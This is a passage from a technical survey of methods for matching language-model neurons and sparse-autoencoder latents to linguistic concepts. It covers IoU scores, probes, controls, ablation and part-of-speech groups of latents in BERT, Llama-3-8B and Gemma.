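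A similar control works for IoU, which involves no probe. In the corpus with 10,000 determiners, 6,000 are "the". A false concept can keep "the" and replace the other determiners with random words that together occur 4,000 times. A unit that fires only on "the" scores 0.60 with both the real and the false concept. A unit that fires on all determiners scores 1.00 with the real concept and 0.43 with the false one. If the two scores are about equal, there is no evidence that the unit responds to determiners other than "the".

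### A good probe with poor units

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by training a probe on the top ones, as in LCA's retraining test. The accuracy depends on both the probe and the units. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired the probe from one method with the units chosen by another.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three methods for ranking units: a slightly modified LCA, Probeless, and a Gaussian method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues published in 2020. The Gaussian method assumes that unit activations follow a normal distribution and selects units one at a time, always adding the one that most improves its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking and added a random one, which made seven rankings in total. They then trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on increasing numbers of units from the start of each ranking. The experiments used multilingual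 BERT and covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, across nine languages, three layers, and attributes such as number, gender and tense.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat random order, which in turn beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or reversed rankings than the linear probe did with LCA's top units. In other cases, the linear probe did better with random or bottom-ranked units than the Gaussian probe did with its own top units.

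Memorisation explains much of the Gaussian probe's success. Beyond a certain number of units, it had lower selectivity than the linear probe with every ranking, and it won most of the part-of-speech tests with poor units. It failed where few or none of the informative units were normally distributed, and was then sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for all of them. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with LCA's, even though LCA's ranking comes from a linear probe. With larger sets, it did better with LCA's. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

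Multilingual models allow another check, because a unit that represents plural number should respond to it in more than one language. Of the top 100 units that Probeless ranked for number in Spanish, 70 were also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Memorised words can't easily explain this, since most word forms differ between the two languages. But in XLM-R, the rankings for most pairs of attributes and languages overlapped more than expected by chance, so overlap for the same attribute is convincing only if it clearly exceeds the overlap for different attributes.

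### Methods that disagree

Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three of the methods train the same kind of linear classifier with different penalties. Lasso uses an L1 penalty, Ridge uses L2 and LCA uses both. The other three are Probeless, IoU and the Gaussian method.

They first used the standard accuracy test. For each of 20 part-of-speech tags, they trained an unpenalised linear classifier to separate words with the tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give 50%. With 30 units chosen at random from a layer of BERT, the classifier reached 81%, and with 100 it reached 92%. The top 30 units ranked by IoU gave 91%, and the top 100 gave 95%. Choosing 100 units by IoU instead of at random therefore raised accuracy by only three points, although 95% would look impressive without the random baseline.

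Since no one knows which units are correct, Fan and colleagues then measured how far the methods agree. AvgOverlap is the IoU between a method's top units and those of another method, averaged over all the other methods. NeuronVote also accounts for rank, with a unit earning more points the higher each method ranks it. The units with the most points form a consensus list, and a method's score is the IoU between its top units and that list. The table compares the two tests for part-of-speech tags in BERT, with a dash where the main comparison gives no figure.

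| Method | Accuracy, 30 units | Accuracy, 100 units | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.53 |
| LCA | – | – | 0.51 |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% | 0.47 |
| IoU | 91% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Ridge | 95% | 98% | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | – | – | 0.17 |
| Random units | 81% | 92% | 0.02 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. Ridge has the highest accuracy, perhaps because it resembles the classifier used in the test, but its units agree poorly with those of the other methods.

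In the pairwise comparison, Probeless and LCA overlap by up to 66%, and LCA and Lasso by up to 64%. IoU and Probeless overlap by at most 30%, although both work directly from activations. These percentages appear to be IoU scores, since random lists overlap by about 2%, the value expected for IoU. If so, two lists of ten units share about eight units at 66% overlap and four or five at 30%.

Agreement also depends on the layer. In BERT, LCA's NeuronVote score falls from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while Probeless's score falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. LCA rankings from the last layer therefore need more checking.

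Fan and colleagues warn that similar methods can form a "lobby" that skews the vote, and that a method that finds an entirely different set of units would score badly. Both problems could affect their own comparison, because LCA and Lasso are closely related and many different sets of units in a model can supply the same information. A method's list of units can therefore be correct even if it overlaps little with the lists from other methods.

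Methods can also agree because they share a bias. Probeless and classifiers with an L1 penalty can both favour units with large activations, whereas IoU with a separate threshold for each unit does not. This might partly explain why IoU agrees less with Probeless. But when Fan and colleagues divided the difference in means that Probeless uses by the range of each unit's activations, the method still scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on NeuronVote in BERT, so the scale of activations can't explain all the agreement.

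### A label that holds in only one corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that a unit can seem to have a different meaning in each corpus. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and took the final layer's vector for the marker that the tokenizer adds at the start of each input. They then looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a unit most.

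For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list looks like good evidence for a label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

Other units showed the same effect. Annotators judged lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were random, and both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random lists. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as units did, a clear pattern in a unit's top sentences is no evidence that the unit is special.

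Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Sentences from the four sources occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space, so each source's top sentences come from a different region. Nearby sentences also tend to be similar, so the top ten often share a feature even if the unit doesn't represent it. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Some directions did keep a meaning across sources. The researchers sorted each source's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. In a single source, the count rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in four sources at once, but most trends found in one source did not hold in all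 four.

Token-level IoU is less fragile than a list of ten sentences because it counts every token, but it still depends on what the corpus contains. Suppose a unit fires on dates and on song titles. In a news corpus with 500 date tokens and no song titles, it fires on 400 of the date tokens and nothing else, so its IoU with "date" is 0.80. In a music magazine that also has 500 date tokens, it fires on 400 of them and on 1,100 tokens in song titles, so its IoU falls to 0.25. Scoring each genre separately would reveal this dependence on the corpus.

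The unit should keep the same threshold in every genre. If we reset it so that the unit fires on 0.5% of each corpus, the unit will appear active even in text that barely affects it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped for only 38% of pairs of sources. A shared threshold would therefore remove some of the apparent meanings.

Another test is to look for examples that contradict the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) did this for a sample of 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for units in GPT-2 XL. Each label had scored at least 0.8 for predicting its unit's activations, but on only ten texts, a mix of top-activating and random ones.

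For each label, Huang and colleagues wrote sentences containing words that fit it. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the unit and checked whether those words fit the label. On average, the units fired on 64% of the words their labels covered, and only 50% of the words they fired on fit the label. One unit labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The resulting F1-scores were almost unrelated to the original scores, with a correlation of −0.1.

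### Chance and noise

A unit can also match a concept only because the researcher tested many concepts or happened to use particular sentences. In the preprint *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes a way to measure both the noise in a neuron's response to a concept and the response expected by chance. Wilam applies it to the 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on program code, using Python constructs such as the "for" loop as concepts.

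The method uses three sets of generated prompts.

| Set | Contents | Example for the "for" loop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The token in its role | `for x in range(n):` |
| B | The same token out of its role | "for" in a comment, a string or a name, or in a one-line expression that builds a list |
| C | Ordinary code | Code generated without regard to "for" |

A program draws the variable names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Set C supplies each neuron's usual mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. These depend on the kind of token and on how far into the prompt it comes, so Wilam computes them separately for 20 kinds of position. Each activation $x$ on the token becomes $z = (x-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$, and a neuron's score for the construct is

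$$D = \bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B$$

where $\bar{z}_A$ and $\bar{z}_B$ are its averages over sets A and B. A score of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its usual standard deviations more than to the same token elsewhere. Like Probeless, this is a difference of means, but it corrects for scale and largely removes the effect of the word itself. The profile of a construct is the list of scores for all neurons.

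To measure noise, Wilam generated the A and B prompts twice, with the same code structures but new names and surroundings. The two profiles had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. A version of the model with random weights gave about 0.71, so a similarity that high doesn't show that training taught the model anything about a construct.

Shuffling the labels "A" and "B" among the prompts and recomputing the profile many times shows how large a profile arises by chance. The real profile was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, with a median ratio of 10.7. A second test compared two halves of the same set and gave similar results. Wilam could run these tests on only 31 of the 188 constructs, because the others lacked stored activations for individual prompts.

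The comparison between a word's roles is the most informative result for dissection. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons that score highest for a construct its carriers. The carriers of the "for" loop and those of "for" in a list comprehension overlap by about 25%. The overlap expected by chance is 5%, and the overlap between carriers found with two samples of loop prompts is 87%. Most of the loop's carriers therefore depend on the word's role. But they also depend on which token represents the word. The tokenizer treats an indented "for" as a different token from one at the start of a line, and the carriers for the two overlap by only 49%.

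Shuffling the labels can show that sets A and B differ, but not that the concept is the reason. For the "while" loop, every B prompt contains a comparison, such as a test of whether one number exceeds another, but only 69% of the A prompts do. Some neurons in the loop's profile may therefore respond to comparisons. Wilam found such differences for all eight compound statements tested. Changing the mix of names and surroundings also moved the profiles by a median of 2.3 times the distance between the two draws, so the measured noise is only part of the uncertainty. The results come from one model and one programming language.

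The same tests would work on ordinary text. For the concept "month", set A could contain "in May 1866" and set B "Theresa May". Words such as "the" rarely have another role, so a false concept would be a better control for them. For an IoU search over 1,000 concepts, the shuffled test should repeat the whole search after each shuffle and record the best score. If we compared each concept with the 95th percentile of its own shuffled scores, about 50 concepts would pass by chance.

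### Units the model doesn't use

Overlap scores and probes measure the correlation between a unit's activations and labels, without using the model's output. A speedometer closely tracks a car's speed, but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car. Similarly, a unit can fire on every noun even though later layers barely use its value.

Ablation tests whether a model uses certain units by setting them to zero, or to another fixed value, and measuring the change in output. Removing LCA's top units from the translation model made translations worse. Antverg and Belinkov got less clear results in multilingual BERT. They could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. When errors did increase, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", so the errors don't connect the units to any particular attribute.

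Zeroing a unit's activation can mislead in two ways. Other units may supply the same information, so a unit that the model normally uses appears useless. And if a unit's activation is usually about 3, zero is an abnormal value that may cause damage unrelated to the concept. Replacing the activation with its average avoids the second problem.

Antverg and Belinkov therefore also tried shifting the units towards another value of the attribute. To change a word from present to past, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tenses' average activations, using larger multiples for higher-ranked units. A successful shift would turn "makes" into "made", not into a different verb such as "prepared". When they tested gender in layer 2 on Spanish, shifting 50 units chosen by Probeless changed 49% of the model's predictions. In 37% of all predictions, the model kept the right word but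 switched its gender, as intended. Zeroing the same number of units changed 1% of predictions, none in the intended way.

Probeless did better than LCA and the Gaussian method in most of these tests, although it usually did worse in the probe tests. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can find and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same. But the comparison favours Probeless, because Probeless picks the units with the largest differences between averages, and the size of each shift depends on those same differences. The model's input also included the original word, so the test measures how the model reproduces a word more than how it predicts one.

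Huang and colleagues tested single units by swapping activations between inputs. If a unit carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the model's answer to match. They found no evidence that the units they tested had the causal role their labels suggested. This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a model through such units, but it doesn't prove that the units do nothing. If many units hold the year, swapping only one could leave the answer unchanged.

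Wilam's ablation gives more positive evidence for large sets of neurons. For 16 Python constructs, zeroing the carriers made the model worse at predicting tokens that the grammar fixes. At the end of pretraining, the loss rose by a median of 0.40 nats more than after zeroing random sets of the same size, equivalent to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.67. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16. Each set contains 7,373 neurons, so the result doesn't establish what any single neuron does.

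The carriers also tend to respond to many constructs, so zeroing them might harm the model more than zeroing random neurons, whatever the construct. Zeroing the carriers of a different construct would be a stricter comparison.

At an early checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, the profiles were about as repeatable as at the end, but zeroing the carriers raised the loss by only 0.06 nats more than zeroing random neurons. The neurons' responses correlated reliably with the constructs before the model's predictions depended much on those neurons, although the effect may be small partly because the model predicted less well at that stage, leaving less performance for zeroing to remove.

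### A short checklist

1. Score the unit on a false concept that keeps the most frequent word of the real one, and test it on words left out of the selection.
2. If you use a probe, report its selectivity, and give the same probe random units and bottom-ranked units.
3. Rank the units with at least two methods that work differently, after rescaling them.
4. Score each genre separately with one fixed threshold, and look for words that contradict the label.
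5. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, and measure how much the score changes with new sentences.
6. Where a word has more than one role, compare its occurrences with and without the concept.
7. Ablate the units, and compare the damage with that from random units and from units matched to another concept. Measure it both on text with the concept and on text without it.
8. If you skip the ablation, claim only that the unit's activation correlates with the concept.

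## Applying the procedure to sparse autoencoder latents

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no single label fits it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model stores a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these combinations, and many now look for concepts in an SAE's units, called latents, instead of the model's neurons.

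Researchers train an SAE on the vectors of one layer. For a vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ has one number per latent and many more entries than $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Without the zeros, the SAE could copy each coordinate of $x$ into its own latent, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

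A latent corresponds to a direction in the layer's vector space, not to a coordinate. Rotating the residual stream and the SAE's weights together leaves every latent's activations unchanged, so the doubts about naming residual coordinates don't apply to latents.

### What stays the same and what changes

The annotated text, the alignment of words with subwords and the scores all carry over, and the threshold is simply zero.

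Typically, only a few dozen latents are active on a token. If 50 of 131,072 are active, the average latent fires on 0.04% of tokens, or about 96 tokens in GUM. Nouns make up 16.5% of GUM's training tokens, so the average latent's IoU with "noun" is at most about 0.002, even if it fires only on nouns. Having so many latents also makes chance matches common. If each of the 131,072 latents fired on three random tokens, about 590 of them would fire only on nouns.

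The spread around this average is wide. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These mostly come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, much as the verb unit 1902 needed two masks. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, far fewer frequent latents appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the model.

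Some of the frequent latents are related to part of speech, and others track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. A few seem to track the text's current topic. One latent in Gemma 2 2B appeared to track facts about casinos in one passage and healthcare in another. No fixed label would fit such a latent, even if the model uses it consistently.

### A full run on Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues applied the procedure to all 17 Universal Dependencies tags in GUM. They used a ready-made SAE from the research group EleutherAI. This SAE has 32 latents for each of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B's residual stream.

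1. Run the sentences through the model, take the layer-30 vector at each word's leftmost subword, and pass it through the SAE. Of the 131,072 latents, 130,246 fire at least once in the treebank.
2. For each tag, train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to separate the tag's tokens from all others.
3. Rank the latents by their weights, keeping only positive ones.
4. Go down the ranking until at least one chosen latent is active on 95% of the tag's training tokens.

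Step 3 drops negative weights, so a latent that only helps rule out a tag can't enter that tag's group, although it could in LCA.

The last step uses a score called coverage. Let $T$ be the set of tokens with a given tag, and $A_j$ the set of tokens on which the latent ranked $j$ for that tag is active. The coverage of the top $k$ latents is

$$\text{coverage}(k) = \frac{|T \cap (A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_k)|}{|T|}$$

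The numerator counts each of the tag's tokens once, even if several of the $k$ latents are active on it. A tag's group size is the smallest $k$ for which coverage reaches 0.95.

The table lists the groups from smallest to largest. Each group's size is the number of non-zero weights multiplied by the group's share of them, both taken from the paper's columns. Test coverage is the share of the tag's tokens in GUM's held-out portion that activate the group.

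| Tag | Non-zero weights | Group size | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 | 97.6% |
| Punctuation | 2,129 | 7 | 94.9% |
| Particle | 1,694 | 8 | 99.3% |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 | 97.7% |
| Numeral | 1,001 | 12 | 99.4% |
| Adposition | 6,511 | 16 | 98.1% |
| Subordinating conjunction | 3,762 | 17 | 97.6% |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 | 97.0% |
| Symbol | 460 | 26 | 88.9% |
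| Auxiliary | 2,651 | 28 | 95.2% |
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Interjection | 1,010 | 38 | 92.4% |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 95.2% |
| Proper noun | 5,252 | 60 | 97.3% |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 | 96.0% |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 94.4% |
| Everything else | 916 | 82 | 72.7% |

The groups have 568 members in total but only 498 different latents, because 12% of the latents belong to two or more groups. A classifier that uses only these 498 latents to choose among all 17 tags is right 87% of the time in cross-validation.

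Closed classes have the smaller groups and come closest to having a latent of their own. The probe for determiners gives one latent a weight of about 5.5, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions gives one a weight of about 4.3. In the probes for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns, no latent has a weight above 0.8. As with LCA, these weights depend partly on the scale of each latent's activations.

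A small group, like LCA's small sets of units, doesn't show that the model represents the class abstractly. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the order in the table mostly to how many word forms each class has. In their test sentences where the determiner is always "the", each occurrence activates the same share of the determiner group.

Group size also depends on the layer. Nouns take 12 latents in layer 2, 38 in layer 15 and 34 in layer 30, while the number for adpositions falls from 71 to 35 to 16. The total number of distinct latents changes little, from 530 to 501 to 498. A claim such as "nouns take 34 latents" should therefore specify the layer, and probably the SAE too, since Bondielli and colleagues tested only one SAE per layer.

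### Why high coverage can mean little

Coverage is a group's recall, so tokens outside the tag don't affect it. A latent that fires on every token would cover all 17 tags by itself. The probe partly guards against this, because a latent that is always active doesn't help it distinguish nouns from other words. But a latent that fires on all nouns and half of all other tokens does help, and it would complete the noun group in one step.

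A large enough set of latents can also cover a tag when none of them is related to it. If $k$ latents fire independently, each on a share $q$ of tokens, the chance that at least one is active on a given token is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q$ at 10%, the lower end of the range that Sun and colleagues studied, 29 unrelated latents are enough for 95% coverage of any tag.

To check for this, Bondielli and colleagues computed a matrix with one row and one column per tag. The entry $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which at least one latent from the group for $c'$ is active. The diagonal contains each group's coverage of its own tag. A group that fires on nearly every token would have values near 1 throughout its column, so its high diagonal value would not be evidence that it is specific to its tag.

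The off-diagonal entries vary considerably. Adjectives often activate the groups for nouns, adverbs and proper nouns. Verbs activate the noun group partly because words such as "drink" can be either. Subordinating conjunctions overlap with prepositions because of words such as "after" and "since". In many of these errors, the group responds to a word's form instead of its role in the sentence.

Bondielli and colleagues summarise each row with a distinctiveness score,

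$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The score is 1 if a tag's tokens activate only their own group and 1/17, or 0.06, if they activate all groups equally. The average is 0.27, so a typical token activates about four of the 17 groups. Determiners and adpositions score highest, at 0.35, and interjections lowest, at 0.09. The formula as printed doesn't measure whether a group fires only on its own tag, although the paper describes a score of 1 that way. For nouns, it adds up the groups that fire on a noun, whereas exclusivity depends on how often the noun group fires on other words, which is in the columns.

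Distinctiveness may also help explain the small noun group in layer 2, where the average score is only 0.15, compared with 0.32 in layer 15. Twelve latents may be enough for nouns there because those latents also fire on many other tokens.

The problem is clearest in the simple template sentences. If we treat every active group as a prediction of its tag, the predictions have an average recall of 0.94 but a precision of 0.19. Each word has about five active groups, of which at most one is right. Part of the excess comes from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of "I saw the cute cat", activations that had appeared on "I" moved to the "1".

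### Word identity and the baselines

For a control task, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word type a random tag and trained the probe again. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and the macro F1 (the average of the tags' F1-scores) was 0.42 on the random tags. For the real tags, they report a macro F1 of 0.97 in the text but 0.78 in a table, and the table's figure fits their stated gap of 34 to 37 points. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

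Another of their baselines makes that conclusion doubtful:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embedding layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Vectors in the embedding layer contain no context, yet they do as well as the SAE's latents. The control task rules out pure memorisation of individual words, but it doesn't show that the latents use the surrounding sentence, because a probe can also use the fact that similar words have similar embeddings. The layer-30 vectors do better than either, so the SAE seems to lose some of the model's information about part of speech. Bondielli and colleagues say the value of SAEs is in breaking the information into parts that researchers can locate, and don't claim that SAEs make better probes.

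Another baseline replaces some of the 498 latents with random ones. Accuracy falls from 87% with all the chosen latents to 69% when half of them are kept, 49% with a quarter and 24% with none. Random latents are a much weaker comparison than random neurons, which may partly explain why these results look much better than those for BERT, where a random 5% of units did nearly as well as the top 5%. If 50 of the 131,072 latents are active on each token, a random set of 498 has only 0.2 active latents per token on average, so on most tokens the classifier has no active latents to use. Random latents with the same firing rates as the chosen ones would be a fairer test.

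### How often a latent and a concept pick out the same tokens

Covering a concept is easier than matching it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares human concepts with latents as sets of tokens, using 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It uses 168,964 entries from the model's vocabulary, each in a short prompt about first letters.

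Most of the 1,628 concepts describe spelling. They include the 26 first letters, 319 two-letter beginnings and 1,101 three-letter beginnings, along with capital letters and leading spaces. The set also has 16 word lists, such as weekdays, months and animals, but no grammatical tags.

For each concept, Zhang and colleagues considered the latents that fire on at least 70% of the concept's tokens and took the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. They counted this latent as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fires on belonged to the concept. A match therefore has an F1 of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an IoU of at least 0.54, far above the threshold of 0.04 used in network dissection.

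Only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter passed. Choosing the latent with the best F1 for each letter instead did not change this figure. In 55% of combinations, the latent's set of tokens included nearly all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97) but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's set. A latent with those values has an IoU of about 0.36, so it would easily have passed the old cut-off.

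The extra words these latents fire on follow a pattern. The latent for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents in general tend to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "the letter near the start". A language model asked to describe the "b" latent wrote a rule that scored 0.93 on held-out samples but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, because the samples contained too few of the tokens on which a broad rule is wrong.

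Zhang and colleagues also tested a round trip from a concept to its latent, then to the smallest human concept containing at least 70% of that latent's tokens. Only 0.3% of concepts led back to themselves, while 37.5% led to a broader concept and none to a narrower one. The lack of narrower concepts largely follows from the method, because the latent must contain 70% of the original concept and the returned concept must contain 70% of the latent, so a narrower concept would still need to be at least about half the size of the original. First-letter concepts led back to themselves in 6% of cases, a higher rate than for most concepts.

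A latent can also miss part of a concept because a more specific latent fires instead. In one SAE, the latent for "s" failed to fire on 682 test tokens that start with the letter. On 306 of these, a latent that responds to "st" anywhere in a word, as in "estanding", fired instead. Someone who tested the first latent only on "stasis" would wrongly conclude that it was unrelated to "s".

How well latents match concepts also depends on how many latents the SAE allows to be active per token. In SAEs with 65,000 latents, an average of 0.3 letters had a main latent that fired on at least half of the letter's tokens when 40 latents were active per token, compared with 8.9 letters when 640 were active. The overall figure of 5% therefore combines results from very different SAEs. It also comes from isolated vocabulary entries, which can provide little evidence about concepts that depend on sentence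 context.

### Latents that depend on a few words

A latent that seems to detect a concept involving whole passages may instead respond to words that usually accompany the concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on latents that seem to detect reasoning. They took the 100 latents whose peak activations differed most between texts with worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into the ordinary text.

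Inserting words clearly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Those figures include small effects, and in the main experiments 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely.

They examined 248 of the remaining latents with a language model, which guessed what each latent responded to, wrote texts without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they shouldn't activate it. They judged none of the 248 latents to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is strict because it can stop after three counterexamples of each kind and doesn't measure how accurately a latent detects reasoning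 in ordinary text.

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity itself favours such cues. Suppose the training penalty removes every coordinate smaller than 0.2. A cue that always adds 1 in the same direction is kept, but a behaviour that spreads the same total energy evenly over 100 directions adds only 0.1 to each and is removed entirely. This model simplifies how an SAE works, but it would also help explain why Bondielli and colleagues found dominant latents for determiners and none for adjectives.

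Dependence on particular words is less of a problem for some part-of-speech tags than for reasoning. There are only a few determiners, so a latent for "the" legitimately belongs in a determiner group. The dependence matters more for open classes. For example, the verb and noun groups both fire on "drink".

### One latent per category, or a group?

The evidence suggests that SAEs do not have a single latent for each grammatical category, although some researchers hoped that SAEs would provide a dictionary in which each latent stands for one concept. The smallest group that Bondielli and colleagues found has four latents, and even the spelling concepts in Gemma-2-2B rarely have a latent that fits them.

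One reply is that the right match for a category may be a group of latents. "Noun" is a linguist's summary of many facts about meaning, word endings and position, and there is no obvious reason for a model to store that summary separately. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a small model in which four latents are active on the word "growing". Two of them respond to it as the "-ing" form of "grow", and together the four describe the word's role in its sentence. This example was chosen because it is unusually clean.

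*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) also provides evidence that such groups of latents can be more than lists of words. It reports that, in an SAE trained on Llama-3-8B, most grammatical concepts, such as past tense or masculine gender, have several latents that matter in nearly all the languages tested, so those latents can't be tied to particular English words.

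There is also a geometric reason to expect that some concepts need a group of latents. In an SAE where $\sigma$ only replaces negative values with zero, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring several latents to be active together can pick out more concepts, namely those with no outside examples in the region spanned by the concept's own examples. With real data, requiring five latents to be active raised the F1 for pictures of tench, a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. But when they also considered SAEs that keep only the largest activations, a single latent gave the best result for 12 of 15 concepts, so the need for a group depends partly on the type of SAE.

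The two studies use different rules for when a group of latents counts as active. Bondielli and colleagues count a group as active if any member is, so adding latents can only increase coverage and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues require every member to be active, so adding latents removes false alarms but reduces coverage. The first rule suits a category made up of many narrower ones, such as nouns, while the second suits a category defined by several conditions at once, such as a capitalised word with a space before it.

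The reply needs a limit on what counts as a group, because with over 100,000 latents to choose from, some group will cover almost any set of words. The random tags from the control task could provide that limit. Bondielli and colleagues report how accurately a probe predicts these tags, but the number of latents needed to cover each one would be just as useful. If a random set of words as common as the nouns also reached 95% coverage with about 34 latents, we could learn nothing about nouns from the size of the noun group.
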